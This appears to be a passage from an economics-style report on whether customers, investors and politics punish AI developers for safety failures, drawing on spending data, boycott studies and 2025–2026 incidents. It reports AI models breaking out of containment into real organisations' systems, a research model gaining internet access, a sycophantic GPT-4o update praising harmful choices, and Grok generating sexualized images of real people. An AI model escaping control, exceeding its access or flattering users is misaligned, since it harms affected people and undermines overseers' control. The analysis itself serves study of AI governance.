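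After the break-in, median AI spending among the top 1% of customers fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 per employee. Ramp suggested summer holidays and falling prices as reasons, and by October the median had risen to about $10,200. These figures cover all AI spending, so they can't show whether customers moved any of it from OpenAI to a rival. But they show no lasting drop in AI spending by the biggest customers.

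Many businesses can also punish a developer while remaining its customer. In May, 52% of Ramp's customers that paid OpenAI or Anthropic paid both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). Such a firm could send most of its work to Anthropic and keep a few ChatGPT subscriptions. The spending figures would at least partly reflect this shift, and they favoured OpenAI.

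Inertia is a poor explanation for why customers stayed. About 90% of audit clients stay after a scandal because changing auditors is expensive, but Ramp describes the cost of switching between AI models as minimal. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that OpenAI's share fell by almost 3 points in April 2026, to 32.3%. (Ramp's later figures are about 7 points higher for both companies, apparently because it revised them, so the April figure isn't comparable with those in the table.) Businesses can evidently leave quickly when they have a reason. At the time, Ramp listed high costs, outages and usage limits as threats to Anthropic's lead, but did not list safety.

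### Whether there was a safer place to go

A customer who wanted to leave OpenAI over safety had only nine days in which Anthropic looked clearly better. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI's announcement. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

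The incidents were not equally serious. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. OpenAI's models had broken out of an environment designed to contain them, so a careful buyer might still have preferred Anthropic. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had recently documented dozens more incidents across all the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Few customers could have told from such disclosures which developer was the most careful, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will have more to disclose.

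Customers who concluded that all the developers were equally careless could have bought less AI. Growth in the number of businesses paying for AI slowed in August, but Ramp had reported slower growth at OpenAI and Anthropic before that, and the share of all businesses paying for AI reached 56.8% in October. There was also no rush to open models, which businesses can run without relying on OpenAI or Anthropic. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share using platforms that offer open models rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August, at almost the same pace before and after the break-in.

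The incident may even have attracted customers. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, calling OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A business that wants help finding weaknesses in its own systems might want a model that can break into a well-defended company. Alspach quotes an investment analyst and an executive at a technology reseller who both expected the incident to increase demand for security products. Buyers got evidence that the model was capable, an experience quality, along with evidence that it was unsafe, a credence quality.

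### The flattering GPT-4o update

Users noticed the fault in a GPT-4o update almost immediately, unlike the Hugging Face break-in, which they couldn't see in their own conversations. OpenAI finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. It made the model so eager to please that it praised obviously bad ideas. Users posted examples, including one in which the model applauded a person for stopping their medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

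In this case customers acted first, but they complained instead of leaving. OpenAI removed the fault within days, so most soon had no reason to leave. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million in early August. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* put OpenAI's share of Ramp's businesses at about 32% in April, and Kharazian's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* put it at 35% in August. Ramp changed its method in between, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but there is no sign of a lasting loss.

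The threat of complaints didn't prevent the release. OpenAI later admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, and that it had released the model anyway because users in a trial liked it. It also said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. Users had rewarded the behavior that made the product worse, much as Hubbard's motorists had rewarded lenient inspectors.

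Model turnover had little to do with how quickly OpenAI got past the scandal. OpenAI replaced the faulty version of GPT-4o with the previous one, and GPT-5 didn't succeed GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model until August, more than three months later. The case mainly shows that concern for reputation can make a company fix a visible fault quickly. Users would not have spent a weekend posting screenshots of a fault that emerged only after months of conversation with a vulnerable person.

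### Grok's images of real people

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Anyone on X could see that the images came from Grok, because its own account posted many of them.

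Grok's edited photographs harmed the people in them, while many of the customers had got what they asked for. xAI's first significant response, on 9 January, was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made the tool easier to police but also gave people a reason to subscribe. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their bans within about three weeks.

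Most of the pressure on xAI therefore came from governments rather than customers or app stores. At the start of February, xAI released a new version of its image and video tool and said that people had made more than a billion videos with it in the previous 30 days, a period that included most of the scandal. The figure doesn't show how many users left, but the tool was still heavily used.

Business customers didn't abandon xAI either. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* put xAI's share of Ramp's businesses at 1.5% in July 2025, and the share was flat in August. It was about 3% in June 2026, five months after the scandal, and 6.3% by October, when the company was called SpaceXAI. Ramp's revisions make the exact growth uncertain, and the share could have fallen temporarily around January, since there are no figures for those months. Businesses that bought Grok to write code may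 also have thought the images didn't concern them.

An earlier Grok scandal shows how a new model can overshadow bad news. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and the next day xAI released Grok 4. xAI's share of Ramp's businesses rose from 0.6% to 1.5% that month. A monthly figure can't show whether customers were impressed by Grok 4 despite the posts or didn't think about the posts at all.

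### What buyers say they would pay for safety

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. People who support such rules would not necessarily pay more for a safer model. A person can sensibly vote for rules that bind every developer and still buy the most capable model, because giving it up alone would not make anyone noticeably safer.

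A choice experiment gets closer to what people would pay. Researchers show each participant several products that differ in price and other features, and ask which one they would buy. In the simplest version, a product's appeal is

β*ₛ* × safety − β*ₚ* × price,

and the ratio β*ₛ*/β*ₚ* is what the participant would pay for one more unit of safety. If adding a safety certificate to a $20 subscription attracts as many people as cutting the price to $16, the certificate is worth $4 a month to them.

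In 2022 Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert used this method to study digital assistants. They found that consumers would pay extra for explanations of what the assistant did, but not for a smaller environmental footprint. Explanations help the buyer, while lower emissions mostly help other people. If safety works the same way, customers would pay to protect their own records but not a hospital they have never heard of.

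Even a well-run choice experiment would probably overstate how well reputation can check unsafe releases. Participants don't spend their own money, and they are told which product is safer, which real customers usually don't know. Studies of privacy have found a large gap between what people say and what they do. For example, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker offered students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a pizza in return for their friends' email addresses. The offer made students much more willing to share the addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy.

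The launch of Claude Fable 5 came closer to testing what businesses would give up for a safeguard. Anthropic had to keep customers' data for 30 days, which can help a developer discover misuse. In its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens (the units of text in which developers measure use) that businesses bought from Anthropic, even though Ramp considered it the best model on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. But Fable 5 also cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as Sol, so the storage rule may have had little to do with Fable 5's low share.

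Anthropic evidently thought the rule mattered to customers. In September it introduced a system that monitors for misuse automatically without keeping the data, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). Whether competition for customers produced a better or a weaker safeguard depends on whether the automatic checks work as well as stored records, and customers would be unlikely to find that out.

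### Separating the incident from everything else

Investors' reactions are even harder to interpret than customers'. xAI announced on 6 January 2026, during the Grok scandal, that it had raised $20 billion, but investors had presumably agreed to most of this before the scandal began. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the expected value of Anthropic's planned share sale was about $600 billion lower than investors had imagined a few months earlier. Pandey blames the industry's troubles on safety scares, but also on political defeats, doubts about returns and scandals involving executives, so nobody can tell from the size of the drop how much the safety scares contributed.

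The biggest obstacle to measuring customers' reactions to safety failures is revenue growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). That is almost 10% a month, so about three weeks of ordinary growth would offset a scandal that cost OpenAI 6% of its revenue.

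By early September, the average price of a million tokens had also fallen 41% from its March peak, to $0.68, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced cuts in the previous month. In the laboratory, sellers who had cheated won buyers back by charging less. The AI price cuts more likely came from competition, but they could still have persuaded customers who were thinking of leaving to stay.

The order of events in July makes it possible to separate the effect of the break-in on customers from the effect of the new model's quality. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and admitted responsibility for the break-in on 21 July. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. For the nine days between the two disclosures, Sol was already on sale and OpenAI was the only developer that had admitted such a failure. Ramp has daily records of how many tokens some of its customers buy from each developer.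 If businesses that used both developers moved work from OpenAI to Anthropic during those nine days, after moving it the other way during the previous twelve, the break-in would be the most likely reason.

Nine days may be too short for a large company to change suppliers, and use of Sol was still growing. Comparing customers who had more to fear from a break-in with those who had less would therefore help. Suppose that between June and September OpenAI's share of tokens rose by 5 points among design agencies and by 2 points among hospitals (both figures are invented). If Sol was equally useful to both groups and prices changed equally for them, the difference suggests that fear of a break-in reduced OpenAI's gain among hospitals by 3 points. The comparison would not measure any fear that the two groups shared.

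Studying the largest contracts would require separate data, because they may run for a year or more and many don't appear in Ramp's data. Developers know which clients renewed, on what terms, and what reasons departing clients gave. A randomised trial would be even better. A company that sells access to many models could show a random group of business customers each developer's safety record next to its prices, show the rest only the prices, and compare what the two groups buy. Unlike a survey, this would measure how customers spend their own money. It would also show whether they stayed with OpenAI because they didn't care about its safety record or because they couldn't easily compare it with other developers' records.

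## Customers divided by politics

Even customers who know every developer's safety record may disagree about which one deserves their money. Suppose a company has two equally large groups of customers who judge the same act in opposite ways. If 10% of one group leaves and the other group's purchases rise by 8%, the company's sales fall by only 1%:

½ × (−10%) + ½ × 8% = −1%.

In the six-week example, releasing early was worth $60 million to Halden and raised the chance of a scandal attributed to it by 3 percentage points. If the scandal drove away 20% of the customers on one side of a political divide, Halden would lose 10% of its future margin, or about $3.2 billion. The expected loss would be $96 million, so Halden would wait. But if customers on the other side then bought 16% more, the expected loss would be only about $19 million, and Halden would release the model.

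Hardly anyone would buy more from Halden because a criminal had used its model to break into a hospital, though some might if a politician they disliked led the criticism. Even if no one bought more, political division could weaken the punishment. If half of Halden's customers dismissed the scandal as politics, a 20% loss of margin would shrink to 10%. With a 50% chance of detection, the largest saving that reputation could deter Halden from seeking would then fall from $3.2 billion to $1.6 billion.

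### When a seller faces two audiences

In *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, Bar-Isaac and Deb (2013) model a seller whose two audiences want opposite things. In each period the seller takes two actions, each of which can suit the left audience, suit the right audience or be a compromise. An audience pays 1 for an action it expects to suit it, *m* (between 0 and 1) for a compromise, and nothing for an action that suits the other audience. The seller can please one audience at no cost. A compromise costs it *c*, and pleasing the other audience costs it *C*, which is at least as much as *c*. At first, the audiences don't know which of them the seller can please at no cost.

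If both audiences see everything, the seller can build a reputation for compromise. It then earns 4*m* − 2*c* a period, whereas a seller that openly favours one side earns 2. Compromise can last if

*c* ≤ δ(2*m* − 1),

where δ is the discount factor, as before. With *m* at 0.8, *c* at 0.2 and δ at 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.54, so the seller can keep compromising and earn 2.8 a period. But if each audience values a compromise at no more than half of what it really wants, compromise cannot last, however patient the seller is.

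If each audience sees only one of the two actions, compromise fails. A seller that naturally suits the left could stop compromising on the action only the left sees, and the right would never know. The seller may then give each audience what it wants in the action that audience sees. Both audiences expect this, so each pays for only one action, and the seller earns 2 − *C*. If *C* is 0.5, the seller earns 1.5 a period, less than the 2 it would earn without reputation concerns.

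Customers of every political party can see what a public AI model refuses to do, but few can see the terms of a classified contract. If a developer promised caution to consumers and unrestricted use to the military, neither might fully believe it. Bar-Isaac and Deb suggest that a seller in this position may do better by openly giving up revenue from one audience.

"Better" here means more profitable for the seller, not safer. If half of Halden's customers wanted six weeks of testing and half wanted none, a three-week compromise might satisfy both groups and still miss the fault. In a companion article, *What is a good reputation?* (2014), Bar-Isaac and Deb also note that when audiences disagree, a stronger reputation for a given trait doesn't always bring more profit. A reputation for caution might help Halden up to a point and drive customers away beyond it.

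### What refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic and won it

In early 2026 Anthropic lost one customer and gained many others through a single decision. Its contract terms let the US military use Claude but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused two days later.

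On 27 February Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from doing business with it. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave existing users six months to phase it out, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). The same day, OpenAI made a deal that would effectively replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified work, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September.

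Two courts have reached different conclusions about the government's actions. Judge Rita Lin blocked them temporarily in March. On 27 August she barred them permanently, ruling that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. But on 25 September, in a separate case under a 2018 procurement law, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude.

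ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge did not think honestly enforcing a restriction was the kind of risk the law covers. Lin's ruling remained in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court probably would.

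Many consumers took Anthropic's side. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower. Nearly four times as many Americans removed the ChatGPT app on 28 February as on the day before. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, when Claude became the top app in Apple's US store. On 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

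A surge in removals can still mean a small loss of users. Removals of ChatGPT ran at about three times their usual rate from 28 February to 3 March. If 0.1% of users normally remove the app each day (an invented figure), ChatGPT would have lost an extra 0.8% of its users over those four days. The number of Americans using it each day was down only 2% on the previous week. Lee also reports a 17% fall in visits to ChatGPT's US website, but the comparison seems to be between a Sunday and a Monday, and people probably use chatbots less at weekends.

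The shift was proportionally much bigger for Anthropic because Claude had a much smaller audience. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so if 1% of its users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Claude's daily users in the US grew by about 27% in three days.

Lee's daily figures stop on 3 March, so they can't show how long the shift lasted. By 31 May ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market had fallen to 46.4%, from more than 50% at the start of the year, according to Sensor Tower figures in Pearl (2026), *ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half of the AI Assistant Market*. Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. In Lee's figures, Claude's mobile audience was about a sixtieth of ChatGPT's. Its market share here is a much larger fraction of ChatGPT's, so the two sources evidently use different measures.

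ChatGPT's loss of share had causes other than the boycott. ChatGPT had started showing advertisements, and Anthropic had been winning business customers since before the dispute. ChatGPT was also still growing. It had 62% more monthly users than a year earlier, while Claude had 640% more. The boycott campaign QuitGPT says 4 million people joined it. Even if all of them stopped using ChatGPT, they would equal only about 0.4% of the billion people using its app each month by June.

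In this case, consumers rewarded Anthropic's restraint, but the government, a customer that could also threaten the company's other business, punished it. A developer that expected the same treatment might decide that restrictions on military use are not worth the trouble, or that they are good advertising. But the dispute was about what a customer may do with Claude, so it did not test whether buyers care how carefully Anthropic checks its models before release or how it has changed its safety policy.

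### How long political boycotts last

The table compares four companies that offended customers for political reasons.

| Company | What caused the dispute | Effect on sales | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goya, food | Its chief executive praised Trump in July 2020 | Up 22% | Less than three weeks |
| Spotify, music streaming | It kept a podcast accused of spreading COVID-19 misinformation in January 2022 | No measurable change | Eight weeks studied |
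| Bud Light, beer | It worked with a transgender influencer in April 2023 | Down 28% | At least three months |
| Tesla, electric cars | Elon Musk's political activity from October 2022 | 40% to 45% lower than otherwise | Still growing in early 2025 |

The Goya result comes from *Frontiers: Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022), which tracked households' purchases. Most posts and news stories were about the boycott, but sales rose because Trump's supporters organised a "buycott", deliberately buying Goya's products. Sales rose 56.4% in heavily Republican counties and did not fall strongly in heavily Democratic ones.

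Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) attributes the imbalance to the fact that only 7% of American households regularly bought Goya's products and could stop, whereas anyone could start. ChatGPT is in nearly the opposite position because it has many users to lose and fewer people left to win over. Claude was more like Goya in early 2026, when its audience was much smaller than ChatGPT's. A political dispute is therefore riskier for the market leader than for a smaller rival, whichever side each takes.

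In a follow-up, *Rejoinder* (2023), the same researchers found that Spotify's subscriptions and revenue kept growing at their previous rate, even though its shares had fallen 12% around the start of the boycott. The data cover only paying subscribers, and users of the free service may have reacted more strongly. The researchers suggest that personalised playlists made it harder to leave. A chatbot that remembers its user's projects may create similar loyalty, although Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing such memories into Claude.

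The follow-up also cites two studies of chief executives who supported gun control, in which the effects on their companies disappeared within 8 to 10 weeks. Losing 20% of its margin for ten weeks would cost Halden about $115 million, far less than the $2 billion needed to make it wait.

The Bud Light boycott lasted longer, and *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024), again by Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, found larger losses in Republican counties. Drinkers could easily choose another beer, and the brand also lost sympathy on the left. Good Morning America reported that some LGBTQ advocates thought its first response was too conciliatory towards the critics. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) attributes the lack of a buycott to the chief executive's statement. Bar-Isaac and Deb's condition may help explain this, since a compromise can't work if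 each side values it less than half as much as getting what it wants.

Losses in Democratic counties then grew, probably because shops gave Bud Light less shelf space, according to the Harvard Business Review version of the article. A consumer boycott can do lasting damage if it persuades distributors to act. AI developers' distributors are app stores and cloud companies, but Apple and Google kept Grok in their stores after the scandal over its images of real people.

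Tesla's losses were the largest and most persistent. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) compared how sales changed in counties with different shares of Democratic and Republican voters. They estimate that Musk's politics reduced Tesla's sales by 1 million to 1.26 million vehicles from October 2022 to April 2025, and increased other carmakers' sales of electric and hybrid vehicles by 17% to 22%. Axios reports in *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) that by early 2025 Tesla's monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without the effect.

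These estimates depend on how well the comparison between counties separates the effect of Musk's politics from the effects of Tesla's ageing models and stronger competition. If they are roughly right, they show that political boycotts don't always fade. Musk kept giving customers new reasons to leave, whereas Goya's chief executive made one set of remarks. Neighbours can also see which car someone drives, but not which beans they eat or which chatbot they use. A developer that had repeated public scandals might lose customers as Tesla did, but a single unsafe release seems closer to Goya's or Spotify's case.

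Buyers may also sort themselves by politics without any boycott. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Consumers Spend Their Money Where Their Votes Are?*, found that a firm's annual sales of an average product were about 30% lower in counties whose politics were one standard deviation further from its own. The gap has widened since the 2016 election. This is a correlation, and the reason may be that firms sell products that suit people who share their politics. But if a developer's customers mostly share its politics already, it will lose few sales over a scandal that offends only the other side.

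### Whether AI customers are partisan

Some people may have left ChatGPT because they oppose autonomous weapons, whichever party is in power, although QuitGPT's slogan attacking "Trump's killer robot deal" made the boycott look partisan. Sensor Tower's figures cover removals and downloads but not how users vote. Anthropic's refusal also won praise from Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was "applaudable" for a company to stand up to the government.

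ChatGPT has a billion monthly users, about three times the population of the United States, so at least two-thirds of them live elsewhere and can't be divided between America's parties. Many of them may have views about the Pentagon, but they have less reason than Americans to buy from a company because an American politician attacked it.

A model's political slant is poor evidence of its customers' politics. Convovo's October 2026 test found slant in Grok and GPT, but a slanted model can have users from every party, especially if they use it mainly to write code. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people how they vote, which chatbots they use and trust, and whether they switched after February 2026. If Sensor Tower can separate its figures by county, researchers could also compare app removals in Republican and Democratic areas, as others did with purchases of Goya's food.

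Musk's politics does not seem to have put businesses off Grok as it put car buyers off Teslas, though this is a rough comparison. xAI's share of Ramp's businesses grew severalfold between July 2025 and October 2026. Among consumers, Grok is so small that Sensor Tower's report groups it with other minor assistants. Politics could be one reason, but so could Grok's late start and strong competition.

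Concern about AI itself is not very partisan. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In Gallup's survey, 80% of US adults preferred safety rules to faster development. If each party has the support of about half the country, at least 60% of each party's supporters must share that preference.

Political division should therefore weaken the reputational check least when a failure hurts customers directly, which is also where the event studies found the largest losses. No party's supporters want a chatbot to leak their medical records or encourage their children to harm themselves, so a company that let this happen could expect little sympathy from either side. People are more likely to divide over safeguards that limit what users can do, such as refusing to discuss a sensitive subject or monitoring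 for misuse. If Halden weakened these, some customers might well see it as an improvement.

Business buyers may care even less about politics than consumers do. They choose models mainly for price and performance, and they didn't leave OpenAI in large numbers after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses rose in October, just after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude.

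Politics can still affect a business through its own customers. After the ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might stop even if it privately agreed with Anthropic, because it could lose a contract by keeping Claude. Many of the largest contractors probably don't pay their bills through Ramp, so Ramp's figures could miss Anthropic's loss of these customers.

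## How AI developers have behaved when safety cost them something

Fear of losing customers can restrain a developer even if few would leave. Most customers stayed after the safety failures of 2025 and 2026, but managers had to make their decisions before they knew that. Those decisions show whether they treated a bad reputation as a financial risk.

### What developers promised

In 2023, leading AI companies made promises to the White House that included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies against these promises, using what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored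 zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its model weights well, since the scheme counts only public evidence and publishing security details could help thieves. But concern for reputation should most strongly affect what the public can see, and even on public evidence, companies that had made the same promises scored very differently.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish policies for handling severe risks, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, when METR, the evaluator that first proposed such policies, compared their policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

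| Element | Policies that include it (out of 12) |
|---|---|
| Protections against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

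The promises that could stop a product are less common than the promise to keep the policy up to date, and they are vague. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost no company specified which capabilities would make it pause development. So although METR found conditions for halting development in eight policies, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had broken them.

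Companies began publishing safety policies voluntarily in September 2023. A California law, SB 53, now requires large frontier developers to publish such a policy and comply with it, so the earliest policies are better evidence of concern for reputation than the current ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to show how its practices matched the Californian and European rules, though it said some of its internal practices went further than the law required (OpenAI, 2026).

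### What OpenAI gave up when it paused

On 18 August 2026, four weeks after admitting that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

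OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Its existing policy requires safeguards for abilities at that level, even during development. So OpenAI was partly keeping a promise, even though this meant giving something up.

But customers didn't wait unusually long for a new model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days after its previous flagship, compared with a median gap of 75 days. Astra might have come out sooner without the pause.

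OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it said frontier training now ran without live internet access and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In August, OpenAI had aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes and expected them to pause the work if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order.

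The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed after 75 days, the median gap. The two pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI would spend money and research time on safety after a scandal, but weak evidence that it would let a rival get ahead.

Anthropic did not pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had argued that its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its new risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, faced the same voluntary federal review, and had disclosed break-ins by their models, so none of these pressures alone can explain why only OpenAI paused.

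The companies differed in other ways. OpenAI's break-in was more serious, and the company had specific worries about Astra. It had also recently lost several senior people who worked on safety and ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would leave if the company didn't pause. If that was the main reason for the pause, reputation did restrain OpenAI, but through fear of losing staff rather than customers.

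### Promises that gave way to competition

Anthropic's policy was one of the eight in METR's comparison that contained conditions for halting development. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to halt development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The new version of the policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic also promised regular risk reports.

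The company whose brand depends most on safety had therefore publicly dropped its most expensive safety promise. Either it expected few customers to mind, or it thought keeping the promise would hurt its business more than breaking it. Its share of Ramp's businesses was higher in October than in May, so any penalty was too small to stop its growth.

But a developer that didn't care about its reputation could have left the promise in place and quietly ignored it. Changing the text in public suggests that Anthropic didn't want to be caught breaking its word. Another possible explanation is SB 53. Once the law required large developers to comply with the policies they published, a strict promise became a legal risk as well as a commercial one. This may encourage companies to promise less, even though the law was meant to make their safety promises dependable.

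Anthropic's position had not changed by the time it filed to sell shares in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did.

Developers also sometimes skip a much easier form of good conduct. They usually release each new model with a document describing its safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its report weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, needed no separate document because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a document in August, after safety researchers at rival companies criticised the omission.

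Anyone could see these omissions on the day of release and knew which company to blame, yet the prospect of criticism did not get the documents published on time. It may have got two of them published eventually. A missing document doesn't prove that the tests weren't done, though. A company that had done them would have saved very little by not publishing the results, so haste is a more likely motive than cost.

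### How fast Anthropic said its research was going

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge how much AI was speeding up its own research. A factor of two was important. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's scaling policy sets a threshold that the company reaches when two things are true:

- It observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
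- AI is plausibly the reason, as opposed to more computing power or other resources.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped the work up considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic went on to write in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

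METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR thought that describing the speedup in progress as "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial beside the uncertainty. By October most of the METR team thought progress was about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. The more serious problem is that Anthropic left its doubt out of the public version, which made the company look safer.

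Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The stated reason for the redactions is credible, since rivals would value a method for speeding up research. But a company with something to hide would give the same reason, and readers can't tell the difference without seeing the evidence.

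Anthropic became less reassuring in the autumn. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's access had ended on 29 October, so Anthropic probably knew what METR was about to publish. It was also now writing for investors, who could sue if it misled them. Either would have been a good reason to stop understating the speed.

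### A leaked bill and three dismissals

Two other disputes began with information that a company had wanted to keep private. On 16 October, Politico published an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in the US Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have required the government to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking a model, and it would have overridden some state laws. According to The Next Web, Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

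The promise came quickly and only after the leak, as one would expect if Anthropic cared about its reputation. But other explanations are possible. Anthropic was due to file its share prospectus ten days later and needed votes in Congress, and the wording may have been a drafting mistake. Anthropic also gave up very little by making the promise, because a draft bill binds nobody.

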